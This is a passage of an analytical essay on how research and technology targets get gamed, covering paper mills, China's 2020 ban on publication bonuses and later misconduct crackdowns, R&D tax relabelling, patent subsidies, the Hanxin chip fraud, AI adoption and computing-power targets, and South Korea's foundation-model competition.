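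A country's average citations per paper can fall without its research getting worse. Suppose it publishes 100 papers with an average of 10 citations, then adds 50 minor ones with an average of 4. Total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,200, while the average falls from 10 to 8, even though the original 100 papers are as good as before. This doesn't settle the dispute, because van den Besselaar and colleagues found that Australia's average had risen too. But the choice of measure still matters, because *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) finds that citation impact tends to rise with the number of papers, while journal prestige may not.

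In 2006, Norway introduced a formula that gave more credit for papers in better outlets. The review *Science of science* (2022) reports that neither a fall in impact nor a shift to weaker journals followed. However, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives* argues that the evidence doesn't show the Norwegian formula working better than the Australian one, which makes the result less encouraging for anyone designing a better target.

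British evidence is less favourable to this kind of funding. Semafor cites a 2023 study of the national assessment that helps determine university funding. Papers published just before the assessment's deadlines appeared in lower-impact journals and received fewer citations. Researchers may have rushed their work, or they may just have published minor papers they had left over. Neither would be fraud, and nobody in the Australian dispute alleged fraud either.

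### Whether the trade still needs the bonus

Most of these studies treat fraud as a researcher's response to incentives, but a researcher who wants to buy a paper also needs a seller. Richardson and colleagues assembled 32,786 papers that experts or screening software had linked to paper mills. The number of these papers published each year was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers and every 15 years for all scientific papers. At those rates, the number of suspected mill papers would grow 16-fold in six years, while the total would grow by about a third.

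Better detection probably accounts for part of this growth. Richardson and colleagues accept that large-scale fraud may have existed long before anyone looked for it. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because the number of fake papers can't exceed the total number of papers. Their evidence that punishment lags behind fraud is more convincing. They expect journals to retract only about a quarter of the suspected papers. Web of Science and Scopus each drop around a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish papers from paper mills.

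They also compared closely related topics in RNA biology. Journals retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing method CRISPR, but up to about 4% of papers in some years on microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) and cancer. Correction rates were similar across the topics. Bonuses and promotions usually depend on the journal, regardless of the molecule studied, so rewards alone are unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap. Paper mills may find microRNA papers easier to write from a template, or may have recruited more editors in that field. The comparison doesn't adjust for the authors' countries, which could explain some of the difference.

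Once a paper mill has templates and friendly editors, it can sell papers to people who were never offered a bonus, for far less than a promotion is worth. Cash bonuses could therefore have helped create a market that no longer depends on them. Nobody has tested this directly, though China's 2020 ban on bonuses is the closest thing to an experiment.

The trade still seems to need some reward. The agency ARDA, for example, replaced journals on its list after Scopus dropped them. The papers in those journals hadn't changed, but universities that credit only indexed papers would no longer count new ones. This may be the most direct evidence that rewards drive the purchases.

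### Formulaic papers from open health data

Generative AI has made some papers so easy to write that a researcher hardly needs a paper mill. The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes data on people's diets, blood tests and illnesses. A formulaic paper takes one of these measurements, such as a vitamin level, and reports that it is associated with one illness. A search in *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 from January to early October 2024.

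The supply of such papers is almost unlimited. With 100 measurements and 50 illnesses, an author can test 5,000 pairs. Even if none of the links were real, about 250 would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and each could be written up as a discovery. The data are genuine, so this is often gaming rather than fraud, but the published findings can be just as false.

The timing suggests that the ease of gaming mattered more here than the reward. The survey data had been public for years, and researchers had long needed papers for promotion. The new factor was language models, which could write the code and the text in minutes. The timing doesn't prove that AI wrote any particular paper, and researchers also copy formats they see getting published.

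### How strong the case is for each reward

There is good evidence that rewards change researchers' behaviour. The best evidence probably still comes from Italy, where self-citation rose most among professors who had not yet qualified for promotion.

It is plausible but unproven that cash rewards cause fraud. Several studies find an association between the two, but they share authors, two use the same set of images, and all depend heavily on data from China. Bonuses were probably one cause of fraud there, but probably not the main one.

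Career rewards are harder to judge because they vary. American academic careers depend heavily on publications, yet the United States has relatively few retractions for its output. In China, where officials often just counted papers, the value of a promotion and the interviews suggest that careers were a stronger motive than cash, but no study has separated their effects. Funding universities by their output has the weakest link to fraud, and even the claim that it lowers quality is disputed.

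The simplest form of the incentive view therefore looks wrong, because large career rewards don't produce the same amount of fraud everywhere. The checking view fits the pattern better, but countries that investigate misconduct also tend to be richer and have older research systems. There are too few countries to separate these factors. In the toy model's terms, the formulaic health papers look like a case where k, the ease of gaming, rose sharply while w, the reward, stayed about the same. An AI target could likewise become unreliable without an increase in the reward if somebody found an easier way to raise the score.

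## Whether China's ban on payments and its crackdowns worked

In February 2020 the Chinese government banned cash bonuses for papers, but it didn't conduct a nationwide audit of retracted papers until 2024. The four years in between give some idea of what happens when a government removes a reward but leaves the checks much the same. The evidence is imperfect because the pandemic disrupted research early in the period, and chatbots that can write a plausible paper arrived before it ended.

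### What the 2020 orders banned

*China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) traces the ban to the first weeks of the pandemic. Chinese researchers had published early findings about the virus in English-language journals, and many people in China accused them of putting publication ahead of controlling the disease. The science and education ministries responded with two orders. Five government bodies had asked for much the same changes in 2018, with little effect.

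In the joint order, 教育部's *关于规范高等学校SCI论文相关指标使用树立正确评价导向的若干意见* (2020), the two ministries told universities to abolish rewards based directly on Science Citation Index indicators, which include paper counts, citations and impact factors. The science ministry's own order, 科技部's *关于破除科技评价中“唯论文”不良导向的若干措施（试行）* (2020), forbade institutions to link bonuses to the number of papers or to impact factors. It also let officials take back any bonus that came out of a national research grant. The ministries were less strict about the other rewards:

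| Reward | What the ministries ordered | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | No bonus tied directly to indexed papers or impact factors | Indirect rewards, such as points that count towards salary |
| Promotion and hiring | Indicators must not be the direct basis for promotion or a precondition for hiring | Papers as one factor among several |
| Degrees | "Not appropriate" to make indexed papers a condition of graduation | Keeping the condition, since this is advice |
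| Quotas for staff and departments | "Not appropriate" to set them | Keeping them, for the same reason |
| University rankings | Fewer official rankings; universities must not publish or promote lists based on these indicators | International rankings, and citation indicators in the government's own funding programme |

The orders also conflict. In the joint order, the ministries rejected judging a paper by its journal. In the other order, the science ministry encouraged papers in "top" journals and left each institution's academic committee to pick most of those journals. It also allowed evaluators to give such papers extra weight, so a *Nature* paper remained very valuable to its author.

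Some rules did change. For basic research, applicants for national projects could submit no more than five papers, at least a third of them from Chinese journals. *The End of Publish or Perish?*, from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, reports that the main science foundation applied the five-paper limit that same year and dropped citation scores from its forms. Additional papers may still help researchers get promoted.

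Local officials did less. Shu and colleagues found that all 31 provincial governments responded, but 15 just forwarded the orders, and the other 16 didn't propose any alternative to counting papers. Shu and colleagues also write that some universities got around the ban by giving each paper a score and converting the scores into salary at the end of the year. But their source is a survey by Quan and colleagues published in 2017, before the ban, so it shows that such schemes already existed, not that universities adopted them to evade the ban.

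### Output and choice of journal

Futao Huang, who studies higher education at Hiroshima University, said in Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) that the ban might reduce the number of fraudulent papers, but also the total number of Chinese papers in indexed journals. The total did not fall in 2020, when Shu and colleagues counted a record 590,649 Chinese papers in Web of Science. That count is, by itself, weak evidence about the ban's effect, because researchers had written many of those papers before the ban and universities had until 31 July to revise their rules.

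Later figures are more informative. According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), China's output in Scopus rose from about 604,000 publications in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. That is growth of about 117%. The article gives 54%, which is the increase as a share of the 2025 total. Citations to China's papers without foreign co-authors also rose, from 15% below the world average for their field and year to roughly average. This is some evidence of better research, although Chinese authors supply more of the world's citations than they used to.

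Tang Li, a policy researcher at Fudan University, told Nature Index that the reform aimed to stop inappropriate publishing, not to discourage papers in indexed journals. Rising output therefore doesn't mean the reform failed, but it does suggest that cash wasn't what kept most Chinese researchers publishing.

The science ministry also tried to discourage authors from publishing in weak journals that charge fees, by limiting which fees a national grant could cover. Shu and colleagues estimated that fees for Chinese open-access papers came to $165 million in 2018, and that between 66% and 94% of those papers would not have qualified under the new rules. Huxiu's estimate for 2024 was about $909 million. The two estimates may not be comparable, but such a large difference suggests that authors did not leave these journals in large numbers.

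### Fraud after the ban

Retractions are a poor guide to when fraud took place. In *Tracking the retracted paper mill articles*, Allen (2026) identified 10,409 retracted paper mill papers up to 2024, 9,137 of them from China, with a large spike in 2023. The spike coincides with the mass retractions at Hindawi, so it does not show that the ban backfired. Oppenlaender found that the typical delay between publication and retraction ranges from weeks at some publishers to years at others.

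Suppose journals eventually retract 100 fraudulent papers from each year's output, 20 in each of the following five years. If fraud halves at the start of 2021, retractions fall only to 90 in 2022 and don't reach 50 until 2026. If journals also become twice as good at catching fraud in 2023, they retract 160 papers that year, even though fraud has halved. Sorting retracted papers by publication year can make fraud seem to fall when it hasn't, because journals have had less time to catch the recent papers.

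*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) looks for suspect papers without waiting for journals to retract them. It uses a language model trained on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper mill papers to find similar text in cancer research published between 1999 and 2024. Oppenlaender summarises the result as a large increase in potentially fraudulent papers, many of them by Chinese authors. Similar wording doesn't prove fraud, and a model trained on old fakes could miss new ones if the mills change their templates.

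More direct evidence comes from the penalties for hospital staff that the National Health Commission has been publishing. 科学网's *严重学术造假！国家卫健委通报一批调查处理结果* (2026) reproduces the commission's sixth batch of paper mill cases, from 5 November 2026. The batch covers twelve manuscripts. Ten were published, nine of them after the ban, between July 2021 and August 2024. The trade clearly continued after the ban, but we can't tell from this batch whether it grew or shrank, because investigators may have concentrated on recent papers.

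In five of those nine cases, an author had to give back rewards. The notices don't describe the rewards, some of which may have been prizes rather than bonuses. The demand appears for some authors and not others, which suggests that those authors had received something, though it could be a standard phrase. 新华网's *第五批涉“论文工厂”学术造假行为调查处理结果公布* (2026) shows that, in the fifth batch, a children's hospital in Jiangxi had to recover rewards and publication fees for a paper from October 2024. Some hospitals seem to have kept paying for papers more than four years after the ministries told institutions to stop.

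Promotion also remained a reward for publishing. One doctor in the sixth batch had used a paper mill to submit an October 2022 article on diagnosing elbow arthritis. His hospital withdrew the professional title he had gained through the misconduct.

### What happens to someone who buys a paper

The same batch includes a doctor at Dalian Central Hospital who bought a paper on breast cancer from a mill and published it in *Oncology Research* in September 2017, as both first and corresponding author. His penalties were:

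- loss of the academic awards he gained through the misconduct, and repayment of the money
- ten years without publicly funded research projects
- six years without promotion, science prizes or talent titles
- six years without seats on academic bodies, reviewing work or new graduate students
- an entry in the national database of serious misconduct.

Three co-authors received a formal warning and a one-year ban from publicly funded research. A fourth received a warning and a suspension from such research, with a year to put things right.

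These are serious penalties, but they came nine years after the paper. In the earlier example, a fake paper cost $2,000 and earned $10,000, and the penalty was $50,000, so fraud paid if the chance of detection was below 16%. If the author discounts future losses by 5% a year, a $50,000 penalty nine years later is equivalent to about $32,000 today, and fraud pays if the chance of detection is below about 25%.

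Penalties also vary a lot. 光明网's *涉数据造假、论文买卖等 国家卫健委通报28起医学论文造假违规案例* (2026) describes a pair of authors in the fourth batch who had bought data. The corresponding author lost access to public research funding for ten years, and the first author for three. A doctor in Jiangxi, punished in the fifth batch for ten cases together, lost that access for life but lost the right to apply for promotion for only five years. The doctor with the elbow paper has to wait just one year to apply again. I think this gets the priorities wrong. Many hospital doctors buy papers to get promoted and may never want a research grant, so a long funding ban hardly affects them.

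One encouraging sign in the notices is that several cases, including two in the sixth batch, concern manuscripts that never appeared in a journal. No journal could have retracted them, so the investigators must have had another source, perhaps the records of a paper mill. If the authorities can get paper mills' customer lists, they are much more likely than journals to catch buyers.

### From the audit to Student Geng

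The 2024 audit covered retracted papers nationwide. The government also set up a misconduct database that can affect a researcher's eligibility for funding and honours. In November 2025 the science ministry began a campaign aimed mainly at retracted papers by Chinese scientists in international journals. *Ministry kicks off a campaign to crack down on misconduct* (Li, 2025) lists the campaign's targets, including plagiarism, invented data, paper trading and fictitious reviewers. The ministry also promised closer oversight of institutions with frequent misconduct and severe consequences for those that cover it up. New rules in early 2026 repeated the threat to institutions. Starting with retractions is practical, but it leaves most detection to journals, which miss a lot of misconduct.

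The best-known cases of 2026 began with Geng Hongwei, who had dropped out of a doctorate in biomedical engineering at Beihang University, reportedly after refusing to help his supervisor falsify data. From April he posted short videos under the name "Student Geng Tells Stories", accusing senior academics at six universities of publishing suspect data. *Student Geng's battle against academic fraud* (Law) reports that four of the universities quickly investigated and removed or demoted the people involved. Some of the responses had slowed by the third month, as public attention moved on.

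On 26 August, the National Natural Science Foundation announced 31 misconduct cases involving more than 40 researchers. Four of them were professors whom Geng had accused, and all four had lost their university posts. According to ThePrint's *China sacks 4 top professors, launches sweeping crackdown against academic misconduct* (2026), three had been deans or associate deans. The foundation cancelled their grants and titles, demanded more than 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) back, and barred them from applying again for three to seven years.

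This took about four months, so Chinese institutions can act quickly when they want to. But Geng made the accusations first, even though the universities had far better access to the original data. The ban on bonuses also mattered little to people at this level. A dean with a national honour stands to gain grants, titles and influence from a paper in a top journal, and the 2020 orders left those rewards in place.

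### The critics and the ministry's reply

Alicia Hennig, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Sweden, doubts that tougher rules will change much. In Times Higher Education's *Crackdown on Chinese research misconduct ‘not a game changer’* (2026), she points out that the government has regulated misconduct since 2006, while the pressure to publish remains. She argues that universities are reluctant to punish their own researchers because doing so damages the universities' reputation, which the government may also want to protect. A professor at a Chinese university expected officials to publicise investigations selectively.

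Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, makes a similar argument in Sami (2026), *Behind China’s retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*. He calls the paper mills "literally organized crime" and isn't surprised that people behave badly when their whole career depends on papers and citations. Law also says that most Chinese universities strictly require papers in leading journals for doctorates and promotion.

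The science ministry defended its record at a press conference on 29 September 2026. According to 每日经济新闻's *科技部：牵头开展学术不端撤稿论文专项整治工作* (2026), vice-minister Qiu Yong described the retraction campaign, action against buyers and sellers of papers, and the use of the database to screen candidates for grants, prizes and the national academies. Minister Yin Hejun said that 123 universities and research institutes were testing new ways of evaluating scientists.

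Qiu's answer is about detection and penalties, which have clearly increased. Yin's is closer to the critics' point, but the pilots cover less than 5% of China's roughly 2,700 universities, even if every participant is a university. Neither answer addresses the conflict of interest when a university investigates its own staff. The threat to punish cover-ups could help with that, provided the ministry carries it out against a prominent university.

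### What success would look like

If the reforms work, retractions should probably rise at first, as investigators work through old papers, and then fall. The share of suspect papers by publication year would be a better measure than retractions, if every year is screened the same way and China is compared with other countries. That share should fall among papers submitted after mid-2020 if the cash ban mattered, and among those submitted after 2024 if enforcement did. If the reforms work, more retractions should also start with an author's own university instead of a foreign journal or a blogger.

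There is no good evidence that fraud fell after the ban on payments. Nearly half of the medical residents surveyed in southwest China in 2022 and 2023 still admitted to buying, selling or ghostwriting papers, and the health commission keeps finding papers bought after the ban. Fraud might have been worse without the ban, especially once AI made fakes cheaper to produce. But the ban removed only a small part of what an author gained from a paper, so neither the incentive view nor the checking view would have predicted a large effect.

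It is too early to look for the second fall, because a paper bought in 2025 may not be retracted for years and the toughest measures date from 2026. Promotion rules would give an earlier indication. Researchers could collect them from a random sample of hospitals, as Quan and colleagues collected bonus policies from universities, and count how many hospitals still require doctors to publish.

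## Government targets for patents, research spending, chips and AI use

Governments also set technology targets, including for research spending, patents, computing power and AI use. These measures seem more reliable than citation counts, because a tax office can demand receipts and an engineer can test a chip. Most of the evidence on whether they are harder to game comes from China, which has set many such targets.

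### Tax cuts for research spending

Since a reform in 2008, most companies in China have paid 25% tax on their profits, while certified high-tech companies pay 15%. To get the lower rate, a company has to spend a minimum share of its sales on research. The reform set this share at 6% for companies with sales below 50 million yuan (the government lowered it to 5% in 2016), 4% for sales between 50 and 200 million, and 3% above that. Companies must also meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates, but these are harder for the tax office to verify.

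Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan and a profit of 100 million, and meets the other conditions. If it reports 29 million yuan of research spending, it pays 25 million in tax. Reporting 30 million instead cuts its tax by 10 million, to 15 million.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Small companies' research spending bunched at 6%, medium companies' at 4% and large companies' at 3%, and no group bunched at another group's threshold. Without the tax break, the number of companies should change smoothly from one level of research spending to the next. Large foreign-owned companies didn't bunch before 2008, when they had other tax breaks, but they also bunched at 3% after losing them.

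To estimate the effect, Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to the companies far from the threshold and used it to work out how many would have been near the threshold without the tax break. In 2011, the tax break raised reported research spending by about 25% among large companies in the affected range, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

Some of this was relabelling. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, alongside items such as business travel and office equipment. If a company relabels some of its travel as research, its other administrative expenses fall as its research spending rises, whereas hiring more researchers gives it no particular reason to travel less. Chen and colleagues found such a drop exactly at the thresholds. At large companies it equalled 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Some companies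 may have had honest reasons, such as keeping better records of research they were already doing. Assuming that a quarter of the drop was honest hardly changed the other estimates.

Chen and colleagues then built a model of large companies' decisions and fitted it to the data. They estimated that, on average, 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled. Real research also rose by a median of 16.4% at the companies that responded to the tax break.

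These figures make the scheme look better than it was, because relabelling made up a much larger share of the increase in reported research spending than of the total. If the company in the example reports 30 million yuan and relabels 24.2% of it, about 22.7 million is real. If the tax break raised real spending by 16.4%, the company would have spent about 19.5 million without it. It therefore reports about 10.5 million yuan of extra research, of which only about 3.2 million is real.

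Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a company's real research raises its productivity by 9%, in line with findings from richer countries. A 16.4% increase would then raise productivity by between 1% and 2%. Taking the reported spending at face value would make Chinese research seem less productive than it was.

There is some support here for both the incentive view and the checking view. In line with the incentive view, a larger tax cut in simulations attracted less productive companies with more reason to relabel. My toy model had only one company, so it couldn't show this effect. In line with the checking view, companies mostly gamed the category that auditors found hardest to check. Purchases are hard to invent because China's sales tax system keeps invoices from both buyer and seller. The simulations also suggest that, where relabelling is common, a threshold can produce more real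 research than a credit for everyone, for the same lost tax, because auditors can concentrate on fewer companies.

### Patents and the end of the subsidies

Local governments in China paid for patents much as universities paid for papers. The subsidies often exceeded the cost of filing, so an applicant could profit from patenting an invention nobody wanted, according to *China Moves to Eliminate Patent Subsidies Amid Shift Toward Quality Over Quantity*, an article from the trade body IIPLA. By the end of 2020, China had 15.8 invention patents per 10,000 people, above the government's target of 12. It also had nearly 7 million utility models, a cheaper kind of patent for minor improvements.

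The timing of patent applications suggests that targets lowered their quality. A 2021 article in *Nature Biotechnology*, as summarised by the Chinese patent law blog China IPR, found that patents filed near the end of the year received fewer citations from later patents. Citations are an imperfect measure of a patent's value, but there is no obvious reason why inventions would be worse at that time of year. A more likely explanation for the drop is that applicants and officials were rushing to meet annual targets.

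In January 2021, China's national patent office (CNIPA) told local governments to stop rewarding large numbers of applications. Its *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration* (2021) also introduced tougher penalties for people who try to patent things that aren't really innovative. Local governments had to end subsidies for applications by June 2021 and for granted patents by 2025 (China IP Law Update, 2021). They had to cut the remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year (Xinhua, *China to end patent subsidies by 2025*, 2022).

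China's patent office granted 394,462 invention patents in the first half of 2025, 28.75% fewer than a year earlier, according to National Law Review's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025* (2025). Utility model grants fell 21.71%, while design patent grants rose slightly. The office gave no reason for the fall in invention patents.

Patents fell after the subsidies ended, whereas the output of papers kept growing after the ban on cash for papers. But stricter examination could also explain the fall in patents. *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents* describes rules, in force since January 2024, under which examiners are to reject utility models that clearly lack inventiveness. Managing IP's *Data* reports that Chinese companies' applications to major patent offices also fell after the subsidies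 ended. Applications are somewhat better evidence about the effect of the subsidies because examiners control only grants, though people who expect a rejection may not apply.

China's government now has a target for "high-value" invention patents. China Briefing's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* reports 16 per 10,000 people in 2025, above the target of 12, and a new target of more than 22 by 2030. A patent can qualify by staying in force for more than ten years or having a counterpart abroad, which are reasonable signs of value. But any valid invention patent in a "strategic emerging industry" also qualifies, and AI is one of those industries. Applicants could presumably raise the count by presenting ordinary software as AI, though that is conjecture.

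### The Hanxin chip

In 2003, Chen Jin, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, announced the Hanxin 1, supposedly the first digital signal processor (a chip for processing signals such as sound and images) developed entirely in China. The government was eager for a domestic chip industry. A panel of senior experts endorsed the Hanxin 1, the university made Chen dean of microelectronics, and he received more than 100 million yuan in public money for further work.

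The chip Chen showed the reviewers worked well because Motorola, his former employer, had made it. He had someone sand off the original markings and print the Hanxin name on it. The reviewers checked that the chip worked, but the government was paying for the ability to design one. To test that, they could have compared the chip's circuits with the team's design files, or asked the team to change the design and produce a new version.

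Early in 2006, an anonymous whistleblower who apparently knew the project well posted the accusations on a university internet forum. Journalists followed up, and the authorities investigated. In May, the university dismissed Chen, and the government barred him from state-funded research and demanded its money back. The fraud had lasted about three years. Nobody in government had looked harder, perhaps partly because officials wanted to show that they had met their target, a motive Goodhart remarked on.

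A working demonstration has the same weakness when used as evidence of AI capability. A copied model performs as well as the original, so a country could meet a target like South Korea's, which is to reach 95% of the leading models' performance, without being able to build such a model itself.

### What the AI targets count

China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national AI plan in 2017. The plan aimed for a "core" AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. In 2023, officials put the industry at about 500 billion yuan, already above the 2025 target. AI businesses had grown, but the total also depends on which companies officials count as AI companies.

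The newer "AI Plus" policy sets adoption targets, under which the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 (State Council, 2025). The policy doesn't define the rate, so it could be a share of people, households, companies or devices sold. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates the policy, but the text doesn't name anyone to check the figures or set a penalty for missing the targets.

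中国电子报 (2025), a Chinese electronics newspaper, lists connected cars, AI phones and smart home products as examples of the devices. If those count, people replacing their old phones could meet much of the target, whether or not they ever use the AI features. 中国电子报 later reported new national standards for grading and testing how intelligent a device is. These should help settle what counts as a smart device, but not what total the percentage is calculated from.

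Local governments have adopted the 90% target anyway. Chongqing's AI plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats it and adds a 250 billion yuan target for the core AI industry. The manufacturing policy, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes a target of selecting 1,000 exemplary companies, which officials can easily meet because they choose the companies themselves.

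China's current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, aims to raise the core digital industries' share of GDP to 12.5%, from about 10.5% in 2024. These industries include far more than AI. SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up* describes the plan's economic development targets as "anticipated", which in Chinese planning means the government expects to reach them but doesn't treat them as binding. They can still matter a lot to ministries, provinces and cities, which, according to the German research institute MERICS, all write their own plans based on the national one.

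The EU wants at least 75% of companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A company needs only one of the three to count, so the EU could meet the target even if many companies used no AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, also publishes a figure for AI alone. In 2025, 20% of companies with ten or more employees used AI, up from 13.5% in 2024. A company counts if it uses any one of several listed AI technologies, however rarely. But the companies answering the survey gain nothing by exaggerating, so this figure is more trustworthy than one reported by officials who have to meet a target.

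Russia's AI strategy, revised by presidential decree in 2024, has targets for 2030 that include AI skills for 80% of workers, up from 5% in 2022, and public trust in AI of 80%, up from 55%. Another target is for 95% of priority industries to score highly on an AI readiness index. A government could raise the skills figure by offering very short courses and the trust figure by wording the survey question more favorably, though these are hypothetical examples and not evidence that anyone has done so.

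| Target | Definition | Who reports and checks it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 plan: core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | Size of the "core" industry, with uncertain boundaries | Ministries and their research institutes | Priority for policy and investment |
| China, AI Plus: above 70% by 2027, 90% by 2030 | Use of smart devices and agents; percentage of what is unclear | Planning agency coordinates; no checker named | No stated reward or penalty, but local plans copy it |
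| China, five-year plan: core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 | Value added by the industries, including but not limited to AI | Government statisticians | Shapes ministry and local plans |
| EU: 75% of companies by 2030 | Use of cloud computing, big data or AI | National statistical offices and Eurostat, by survey | Annual progress reports and recommendations to member states |
| Russia: AI skills for 80% of workers by 2030 | Share of workers able to use AI | Mostly the government itself | Annual report to the president |

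China could measure AI use independently of local governments. 魏 (2026) describes how a local team of the National Bureau of Statistics surveyed 200 manufacturers in the city of Hefei. These teams answer to the national bureau, not to the city whose results they measure. Similar surveys in randomly chosen cities would help check local claims.

### Idle computing centres

Computing power is the AI target where critics most often complain of waste. In 2023, Chinese ministries set a goal of 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for AI. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official figure for AI at the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS, about fifteen times the goal. Capacity grew very fast, but the two figures probably also measure different things.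 A chip can do several times as many calculations per second with short, less precise numbers as with long ones, and figures for AI computing are usually based on short ones.

These totals are also theoretical maximums, so they include chips that nobody is using. 虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that China had more than 500 AI computing centres in June 2026, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Local governments judge the projects by investment, server racks and theoretical computing power, while companies care about how much an hour of computing costs. Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties are winning data centre investments that some major cities wanted.

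The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, gives the most detailed national figure. It estimates that AI centres could supply about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 (a card-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. A Tencent Cloud manager puts average use at 30% by a different calculation. He estimates that chips are busy 50% of the time and run at 60% of their theoretical speed while busy, and multiplies the two.

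On the Tencent manager's figures, chips are idle half the time, which is a lot but less than 虎嗅网 reports. It misreads the calculation to mean that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power are wasted on idle chips, when even a centre that was busy all the time would score only 60%.

*中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, lists five things people mean by utilisation: how many racks contain equipment, how much of the equipment is switched on, how heavily the chips are used, how much of that use advances the training of a model, and how much of the capacity earns money. It also criticises a widely shared estimate that up to 80% of Chinese data centres may be idle, because the estimate combines AI centres with ordinary ones.

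The same article documents a centre for about a thousand AI chips in a western city. Less than half of its racks held equipment, and the installed servers ran at less than 30% of capacity. If the two figures can be combined, the centre was using less than 15% of its planned capacity. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

Leading providers' data centres are nearly full, with utilisation of 90% to 95%, according to 虎嗅网. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes the idle capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and a mismatch between supply and demand, and reports that advanced chips remain scarce. A manager quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* calls having a surplus and a shortage at the same time "the real problem". Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese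 AI Infrastructure Boom*, call the assumption that Chinese data centres are empty "lazy", and note that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of fifteen.

Local governments have built substantial capacity that few customers want, but it's less clear how much of this is gaming. Some officials may have built centres mainly to report their size, which is gaming the target, but others may have just overestimated demand. Construction subsidies also attracted investors who knew little about the business. Comparing places where officials faced strong targets with similar places where they didn't could separate these causes, but nobody seems to have done this. The planning agency has since tightened the rules for new large centres.

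Growth figures can also mislead when they compare different things. 虎嗅网 reports that data centre capacity in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has grown more than tenfold, from about 1.2 to 12.5 gigawatts, but the earlier figure covers only centres in operation, while the later one includes planned centres. This may be an innocent mistake, but a local government could use the same comparison to exaggerate its growth.

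### Inflated AI use

Some of the clearest accounts of people inflating their AI use come from companies. 虎嗅网's *打工人，开始“表演”AI提效* (2026) interviewed staff at Chinese technology companies that had begun to measure employees' AI use. One man at an online retailer in Hangzhou said his team was ranked every week by how much AI each person used. The top-ranked colleague told him that before going to bed she had an AI write a plan for the whole year, which she never read. He started running an AI "competitor monitor" at his desk while watching short videos.

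In June, his company switched from measuring usage to measuring results, and the staff adapted. He had used AI to transcribe a half-hour recording of his boss, and reported it as building a "process for structuring voice information". The company chose it as an example of excellent AI use. Another time, he used AI to write a notice that would normally take ten minutes, so that he could mention it in his weekly report. The AI made up figures, and the job took half an hour.

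Another company cut 20% from employees' performance assessments if their AI usage rate was below 70%. The article also cites a survey of 1,000 full-time US workers, 48% of whom admitted exaggerating how often they used AI or how much they knew about it. These anecdotes and self-reports show that usage is easy to fake, but they don't show how much of companies' measured usage is fake.

China's National Data Administration publishes the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) that AI models process each day. It rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Most of this 1,400-fold increase is probably genuine use, but it doesn't mean that AI did 1,400 times as much useful work. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and agents can use many tokens on one task. The plan that nobody read also added to the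 count. Any claim that officials have inflated the national total would be conjecture.

Chinese authorities have a similar worry about what they call formalism, or work done for show. *新表象老病根，这些形式主义得治* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's main newspaper, 人民日报, criticizes how in some places each level of government raises the targets it passes down and assesses its subordinates too often. The article is about government in general, but the same practices could turn a loose national AI target into a strict local one. 中国信息通信研究院's *数字政府建设发展研究报告* (2025) lists several official rules against formalism and vanity projects in digital government.

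In December 2026, the party journal *Qiushi* published *思考怎能交给AI*, a letter from a court employee in Hebei province. 洪 (2026) writes that some officials now type a few keywords into an AI and get a polished but empty report within seconds. He doesn't accuse them of inflating their AI use, and one letter can't show how common this is. But if a government counted such reports towards an adoption target, they would appear as successful AI use.

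## South Korea's target of 95% of leading models' performance

South Korea chose an AI goal that sounds much harder to fake than an adoption rate. In June 2025 it launched a competition to build a domestic foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt for many products. The goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). This is the clearest case so far of a government tying money and survival in a competition to how well a model performs.

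The science ministry picked five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to evaluate them twice a year and drop one each time, until two remained in the first half of 2027. The Korea Times' *Consortia unveil models for national AI project* puts the government's support at about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and staff.

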